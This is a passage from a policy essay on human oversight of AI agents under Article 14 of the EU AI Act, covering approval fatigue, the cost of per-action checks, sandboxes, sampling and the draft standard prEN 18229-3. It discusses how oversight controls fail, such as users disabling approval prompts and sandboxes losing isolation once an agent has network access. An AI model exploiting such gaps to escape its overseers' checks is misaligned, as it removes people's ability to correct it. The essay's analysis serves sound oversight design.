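Their position paper reports no new experiment. Much of its evidence on skill loss comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays with a chatbot, and the colonoscopy studies show how uncertain such effects can be. The paper also relies on the developer interview study, which Passi co-wrote, so the two aren't independent. The evidence for approval fatigue is stronger. The distinction between fatigue and skill loss matters because a break may cure fatigue but won't restore a lost skill.

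Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. They add that agents are improving too fast for people to keep up. Anthropic's figures suggest that many users have already adapted by switching off the approval prompts.

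Mitchell and colleagues partly accept the objection that better tools and explanations will solve the problem. But they point out that explanations can persuade people even when they are wrong, and that tired people still need breaks, even with a better screen.

The third objection is that developers will align agents so well with what people want that nobody needs to watch them. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that training on the ratings of inattentive users could make agents worse. They understate the objection, because by the break-even formula, checking every action stops being worthwhile once errors are rare enough, long before an agent is perfect. That still only justifies checking less often.

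### The cost of checking every step

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the longest tasks a model can complete at least half the time, based on how many hours they would take a skilled person. That length doubled every four months in METR's original measurements, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that models are still improving quickly at work relevant to AI research, but that their abilities are getting harder to measure.

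The exact lengths are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), found that a systematic error in the human task times could shift METR's estimates by a factor of 2.3 either way, although the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Models are also weaker at tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America reports that AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Choosing a nurse is probably more like designing an evaluation than fixing a bug.

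Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions on a task that would take a skilled person 30 hours. Checking each action for 30 seconds would take more than eight hours, and at 108 seconds each, checking would take as long as doing the task by hand. If the agent fails half of such tasks, it replaces an average of only 15 hours of work per attempt, so using it saves time only if each check takes less than 54 seconds. That is very little time to judge an action that may depend on hundreds of earlier ones.

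The recruitment agent might take five actions for each of the 300 applicants: open the application, extract the facts, score them, draft a message and send it. Approving all 1,500 actions at 30 seconds each would take 12.5 hours. In 15 hours, the recruiter could spend three minutes reading each application and would know far more about the nurses than after approving the agent's actions.

### Using the overseer's time better

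The main alternatives to approving every step support different abilities in Article 14(4):

| Remedy | In the recruitment agent | Ability it mainly supports |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer but weightier approvals | One approval before the messages go out, with the ranking attached | (d) disregard or override the output |
| Limits on what the agent can reach | It can read applications but not delete them | (e) stop it safely, since less can have gone wrong |
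| Reversible actions | Messages wait for a day before they go out | (d) reverse the output, and (e) stop it safely |
| Sampling after the fact | A recruiter rereads 20 of the rejected applications | (a) detect unexpected performance |
| Better interfaces | The recruiter records a view before seeing the agent's ranking and the facts behind it | (b) stay aware of automation bias, and (c) interpret the output |

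Some evidence supports asking for fewer approvals. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, but only 3% of requests to take a single action. Some of them may have changed their minds about what they wanted, but they do seem to read the plans. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* lets the agent code without prompts but checks its reviews of colleagues' work himself. Approving a plan isn't enough, though, because the agent may depart from it. The recruiter's main approval should come just before the messages go out, when the results are visible and still reversible, although one careless click then affects 300 people.

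Limits on an agent's access work even when nobody is paying attention. Developers often run an agent in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that keeps it from damaging anything outside. But Anthropic notes that a sandbox takes work to maintain and that giving the agent network access breaks the isolation. A recruitment agent has to contact people outside the hospital, and no limit on access will stop it from ranking applicants badly.

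Coding agents' changes are easier to undo because version control software keeps earlier versions of each file. The hospital can imitate this by delaying the messages, but the delay helps only if somebody uses it to check them. If the recruiter presses a stop button halfway through, 140 nurses may already have a rejection while 130 wait. In a safe state, the remaining messages would stay unsent and the recruiter could see who had received one.

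That delay is a good time to check a sample. If 5% of the 270 rejections were wrong, rereading 20 at random would give the recruiter about a two in three chance of finding at least one of the errors. The hospital could then hold back the whole batch. Checking the sample a week later would mostly help future applicants.

Better interfaces may be the hardest remedy to sell. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce their overreliance, which gives providers a commercial reason to leave such features out. They also suggest planting known errors to see whether the overseer catches them. A hospital could use this test to find out whether its one big approval is a meaningful check.

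A recruiter could read the 30 shortlisted applications and 20 of the rejected ones in two and a half hours, a fifth of the time needed for the 1,500 prompts. But the other 250 nurses would still be rejected on the agent's ranking alone, which the GDPR may not allow. To avoid that, the recruiter would have to read all 270 rejected applications before the messages went out. That would take 13.5 hours at three minutes each, and because the recruiter would also read the shortlist, the agent would save no reading time.

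## The draft European standard on human oversight

Article 14 doesn't specify how many of the 270 rejected applications a recruiter has to read, or how soon an overseer must be able to act. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing a European standard to supply such details. Their members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries, including DIN in Germany and BSI in Britain.

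### Who writes it and what a provider would gain

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. National standards bodies appoint its experts. Its working group on "foundational and societal aspects" is responsible for human oversight. The Commission replaced its original request for AI standards in 2025, after the Act had become law. The new request set a deadline of August 2026, according to a presentation by the Council of the EU. That deadline has also passed without a finished standard on oversight.

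The standard is voluntary, but once the Commission has cited it, a provider who follows it gains the presumption of conformity. An authority that finds the oversight inadequate would then have to rebut that presumption. A provider who uses another method has to justify that method itself.

The European Commission reviews each standard before citing it. In its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission describes the checklist it will use. A standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. Its requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources.

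The last criterion is hard to apply to human oversight because oversight depends heavily on the overseer's skill and workload. A standard could probably require a provider to state how much training overseers need, but it could less easily specify how many overseers a hospital or a water company should employ.

Seven Commission officials observe the committee's work but have no vote. In February 2025 the Commission also reviewed all existing drafts and found problems with, among other things, the level of detail in their technical requirements.

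### From a combined draft to Part 3

A single draft standard originally covered logging, transparency and human oversight. *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), an article from the German engineering association VDE, still described the forthcoming standard that way in February 2026. VDE expected it to cover the link with risk management, measures for deployers, and the skills that overseers need.

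The committee then split the draft into parts. In March, Serbia's standards body listed a Part 3 on transparency and human oversight. DIN, Germany's standards body, lists a Part 3 on human oversight alone, with a project start date of 29 May. Logging is now Part 1 and transparency Part 2, so a provider who wants to know what an overseer should be able to see may need all three parts.

The draft of Part 3 is prEN 18229-3, where "prEN" marks a draft European standard. BSI published it on 30 July 2026 and DIN on 7 August, and the public enquiry in Germany ran until 7 October. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), anyone in a member country can comment during an enquiry, even if they don't belong to a standards body. BSI's comment page for *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* shows four comments.

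The national bodies also cast weighted votes at this stage, and CEN requires a body that votes against a draft to give reasons. Normally the committee then works through the comments and holds a second, formal vote. Because the AI standards were so late, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that they could skip the formal vote and publish if the enquiry vote is positive. In that case, comments from the enquiry are left for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

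The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned of lost consensus and "serious unintended consequences". Supporters reply that the enquiry remains open to everyone. That is true, but the enquiry is less of a safeguard if comments can't change the version companies will use first. If Part 3 takes the shortcut, a reader could point out a serious flaw in October and still find it in the published standard. The Commission could refuse to cite that version, although after so many delays it would be under pressure to accept it.

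In early December 2026, DIN's project page showed no vote result or final standard after the August draft. The committee's standard on quality management entered into force on 14 October, three months after it was adopted on 12 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). Even if the vote on Part 3 succeeds, providers of Annex III systems may have well under a year to adapt before their duties begin in December 2027.

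### An alarm tool in a water network

Suppose a water company's control room receives 1,000 alarms a day from pumps, pipes and treatment works. An AI tool marks 50 of them as urgent and puts the other 950 on a low-priority list. The operator deals with the urgent alarms first and can change any alarm's priority. The tool would probably be high-risk, because Annex III covers safety components in the supply of water and Recital 55 gives systems that monitor water pressure as an example.

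The tool's worst mistake would be to put a serious alarm on the low-priority list. How much that matters depends on the event:

| Event | Time before it does harm | What can prevent the harm |
|---|---|---|
| A pump stops and sends a pressure wave through a pipe | Seconds | A relief valve that opens by itself |
| Chlorine dosing fails at a treatment works | 40 minutes, when untreated water leaves the storage tank | An operator, who needs 15 minutes to find the cause and close the outlet |
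| A pipe develops a slow leak | Days | A repair crew |

These times are invented, but an engineer could measure them for a real network.

### What the draft covers

DIN sells the draft from €105.20 and publishes its table of contents for free. The headings show which problems the draft addresses but not how strictly. In a European standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, and a clause on reaction time could contain either.

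The requirements begin with risk management, where DIN lists clauses on identifying risk scenarios and on the "reaction timeframe". In the water company's chlorine scenario, the operator must notice the alarm within 25 minutes to have 15 minutes left to act.

Another clause deals with the "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention". The pressure wave is such a case, since no operator can respond within seconds. A strict rule would require the provider to show that a relief valve or equivalent protects the pipe, while a weak one might only require the provider to record that nobody could have intervened.

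A clause on "overload and conflict" could matter even more in practice, because the Act sets no limit on workload. If the operator checks the low-priority list every 15 minutes, it will usually have about ten new alarms. At 30 seconds each, the check takes five minutes, so the operator reaches even the last alarm in the batch within 20 minutes. But if a storm causes five times as many alarms, each check takes 25 minutes and the next one is due before it ends. The operator is then most likely to miss the chlorine alarm when the network is under most strain.

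The draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. In the control room, an engineer might reread last week's low-priority alarms and discover a leak, an operator might respond to an urgent alarm, and another operator might watch a live map of the pressure. Alert-triggered intervention fails when the tool makes its worst mistake, because the operator gets no alert. The company would need an alert that doesn't depend on the tool, such as a fixed rule that always puts chlorine alarms at the top.

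The draft standard next covers the measures that a provider leaves to the deployer, with a clause on "limitations on residual risk". The provider of the alarm tool could tell the water company in the instructions to check the whole low-priority list every 15 minutes. That would take almost eight hours of work a day, nearly as long as reading all 1,000 alarms. Article 14(3) doesn't specify how much of the risk providers can pass on this way. A limit would give providers a reason to build in the fixed rule for chlorine, which takes none of the operator's time.

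Judging by its headings, the draft goes further than Article 14 on automation bias, with one clause on awareness and another on testing. The testing clause fills less than a page, so it is probably too short to set out a full experiment unless it refers to another document for the method. No heading mentions the opposite problem, where people wrongly override the system, but the text of a clause could still cover it.

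The draft also has separate clauses on how an overseer can disregard, override and reverse an output. Article 14(4)(d) uses these words without defining them. If they have their ordinary meanings, the operator disregards the tool by reading the alarms in order of arrival, and overrides it by moving one to the top. If the tool has closed an alarm as a duplicate, the operator reverses that by reopening it, but this won't help if people have already drunk untreated water.

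The last of these functions is moving to a safe state. Switching off the alarm tool would leave operators with one unsorted list of alarms, which could reach 5,000 in a day during a storm. A simple ranking by sensor type would be a safer fallback, and operators would need to practise with it beforehand.

Apart from its rules on biometric matches, the draft isn't specific to any sector, so it could hardly set one reaction time in minutes for water networks, hospitals and job applications. A clause requiring each provider to calculate the reaction time for each scenario would be more useful. The draft of Part 1, on logging, links its general requirements to "levels of traceability". The headings of Part 3 contain no comparable levels of oversight, and there are several ways to define such levels.

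### Setting a level by autonomy

The most familiar way is to specify how much the system may do without a person. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), distinguishes three approaches in a guide revised in December 2025. Under human *participation*, people can intervene in every decision cycle. Under human *control*, they can intervene during the system's life cycle and monitor its operation. Under human *command*, they oversee the system's overall activity and decide when and how to use it.

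AESIA acknowledges that participation in every decision is often neither possible nor desirable. For the alarm tool, an operator would have to approve all 1,000 rankings, which would remove most of the tool's benefit. The company would more likely choose control, where an operator can watch and correct the rankings.

The guide sensibly adds that, other things being equal, the less oversight people can exercise, the more demanding the verification and governance should be. If operators rarely open the low-priority list, somebody should test more thoroughly what the tool puts there. But AESIA doesn't give a formula for how much extra verification makes up for a given reduction in oversight. The word "control" also covers both an operator who checks the list every 15 minutes and one who checks it once a day, though only the first would reliably catch a chlorine failure in time.

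The guide isn't binding, and AESIA describes it as a stopgap until the harmonised standards arrive. An international document, ISO/IEC 42105, will also offer guidance. Work on it began in August 2023, and the German enquiry on the draft closed in February 2026. Genorma's catalogue entry, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2024), describes the document as covering human control and monitoring throughout an AI system's life cycle, for all types of organisation. The water company could therefore use ISO/IEC 42105 directly, whereas the European draft is written mainly for providers.

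Following ISO/IEC 42105 wouldn't by itself create a presumption of conformity with the Act. The Commission has already rejected ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on AI management, as a substitute for the European standard on quality management, because ISO/IEC 42001 uses "risk" in a different sense. A water company that followed ISO/IEC 42105 might still improve its oversight, but it couldn't assume that its supplier had met Article 14.

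### Setting a level by time

A standard could instead compare the time before harm occurs with the time a person needs to notice, decide and act. This would rule out relying on the operator for the pressure wave and would require the operator to see a chlorine alarm within 25 minutes. For the leak, a daily review would be enough. The nuclear regulators' 30-minute rule works this way.

An authority can check much of this without an experiment, by looking at how often operators open the list, how long they take to close a valve, and how large the tank is. A time limit also forces the provider to consider each scenario separately, which a label such as "human control" doesn't do.

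But people who have enough time may still use it badly. The operator might open the chlorine alarm after five minutes and dismiss it because the tool ranked it low. For a program that ranks job applicants, a time limit would achieve very little, because recruiters usually have days and can still approve a bad ranking.

### Setting a level by results

The most direct method is to measure how well people and the system perform together. The provider could replay recorded alarms to operators with and without the tool, and also count the mistakes the tool makes on its own. The standard might require operators with the tool to handle at least 98% of emergencies in time and to do no worse than those without it. The test would also show how often operators correct a wrongly ranked alarm and how often they demote a correctly ranked one.

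Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding forms of effective oversight that could serve as targets. In a *handover*, people take over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In *error detection*, they notice a wrong output and decide whether to override it. In *synergy*, person and system together outperform either alone. The water company could test handover in an afternoon by switching the tool off during a drill, but testing for synergy requires all three comparisons above.

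To show with 95% confidence that operators miss fewer than 2% of emergencies, the company would also need 149 emergencies without a miss. If it has three real ones a week, that takes almost a year. A simulator could present 149 in a few days, but emergencies that frequent would probably be easier to catch than real ones.

In their 2025 paper on compliance testing, Langer and colleagues also point out that people trained in psychology or related fields must plan and interpret such studies. They add that results from one control room may not apply to another, and that it's unclear whether a provider should repeat the test after every software update or change of staff.

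The Commission's checklist adds another problem, since a team's score partly reflects its members' competence. A provider could address this by testing a mixed group of typical operators and publishing the result as a property of the tool. The water company would still need to check whether its own staff perform as well.

### Setting a level by checklist

A checklist takes much less work. Langer and colleagues give three sample items drawn from Article 14: the overseer has been told about the tendency to trust AI too much, the overseer has had adequate training, and there is a stop button. An auditor could confirm all three at the water company in a morning, even if no operator had opened the low-priority list for a month.

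Adding more items helps only up to a point, because each one can be made more specific. The auditor could ask how long the training lasted, who taught it, and whether it covered storms. Still, having no concrete standard is worse. Langer and colleagues warn that almost any arrangement could then count as compliant, since a company can always justify its own afterwards as the best possible. The uncertainty would be hardest on small businesses without a compliance department.

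The four methods would catch different failures:

| Basis | A possible rule for the alarm tool | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | The operator can see and change every ranking | Nobody opens the low-priority list |
| Time | The operator sees every chlorine alarm within 25 minutes | The operator sees it and dismisses it |
| Results | In a test, operators with the tool handle 98% of emergencies in time | They are less alert when emergencies are rare |
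| Checklist | Training, a warning about automation bias and an off switch are in place | None of these changes what operators do |

### Combining the methods

A single level may also be too crude because several people oversee the same system over different periods. Gaube and colleagues separate *real-time*, *systemic* and *compliance* oversight. At the water company, the operator who moves a chlorine alarm to the top does real-time oversight. An engineer who notices over several weeks that the tool ranks alarms from new sensors too low, and has it retrained, does systemic oversight. In compliance oversight, a compliance officer might order the retraining after customers complain about the water.

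The operator's part is best specified as a reaction time in minutes, and the engineer's as the number of misplaced alarms that would accumulate before anyone noticed the pattern. If the standard set only a reaction time, the company could comply and still let the tool get steadily worse.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining a checklist with experiments, for example by running an experiment when the checklist gives no clear result. That would keep costs down, but it would miss a control room that passes every checklist item but whose staff never open the list. It would be better to decide whether to run an experiment based on how much the provider's safety case relies on the overseer. British chemical plants already follow this principle. A company that claims an unusually large risk reduction from an operator's response has to meet a stricter standard.

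For the alarm tool, every provider would calculate the time available in each scenario and show that the necessary controls work. If a fixed rule always puts chlorine alarms at the top, the operator doesn't have to find them among hundreds of others, and a short drill may be enough. A provider that relies on operators to find those alarms should have to prove by experiment that they do.

### Who should decide

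Some of these choices depend on technical facts, such as how long it takes to close a valve, but no measurement can settle how many wrongly rejected job applicants are acceptable, or how much a welfare office should spend to catch one more mistake. In September 2025, the European Ombudsman noted in *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about how to protect fundamental rights.

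The inquiry followed a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society group, which argued that a few large companies dominate the work. The group relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In 2016 the Court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in 2024 it found an overriding public interest in access to certain harmonised standards. The group concluded that the process of writing them must also be open. It wanted the public to know who the experts work for and which clients the consultants represent, and to be able to read minutes and working documents.

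The Commission disagreed, arguing that a draft has no legal effect until the Commission cites it, so the public's right to read the law doesn't extend to drafts and minutes. It said that publishing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. It also said that if the committee had to follow the conflict-of-interest rules for the Commission's own expert groups, AI companies couldn't take part and the committee would lose expertise it needs.

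The point about expertise is a good reason not to exclude people who work for AI companies, but it doesn't justify keeping their employers secret. An engineer at a company that sells alarm tools can disclose her employer and still draft the clause on alarms, and readers can then judge her arguments with that in mind.

The Commission also cites a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the committee's experts. The survey doesn't answer the complaint either, because the Commission has no official figures on whom the experts represent, and some of the independents may be consultants with undisclosed clients. A headcount also doesn't show who can afford to attend. The Commission acknowledges that the cost and length of the process make it hard for civil society groups to contribute to international standards, even though the EU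 funds some of them.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, decided the case on 25 November 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, and that the substance of the standards would be meaningfully reviewed before approval. But she stressed the importance of transparency and suggested how the Commission could encourage the bodies to be more open.

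This clears the Commission of mishandling its own role, but it doesn't establish that private committees should make decisions about rights. The Commission's review is a real check, and Parliament or a member state can formally object to a standard after it is cited. However, both come late, when companies may already have designed their products around the text.

Working conditions raise a similar issue. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU on behalf of employers, workers and civil society, insists in *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market* that standards must not regulate working conditions. Yet a limit on how many alarms one operator handles per hour is both a safety measure and a working condition. The standard could instead require the provider to state the highest alarm rate at which operators in a test still caught the emergencies. That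 would describe the product, as the Commission's checklist calls for, and leave staffing to the company, its unions and national law.

A hiring program has no such way around the problem. Someone has to decide how many unfair rejections are tolerable and how much human reading is enough to prevent them. The Commission could set minimum levels itself in "common specifications", which the Act allows when standards are missing or inadequate, but it told the Ombudsman it had no plans to do so. Its promised guidelines on Article 14 won't be binding, but the Commission would at least have to defend them in public.
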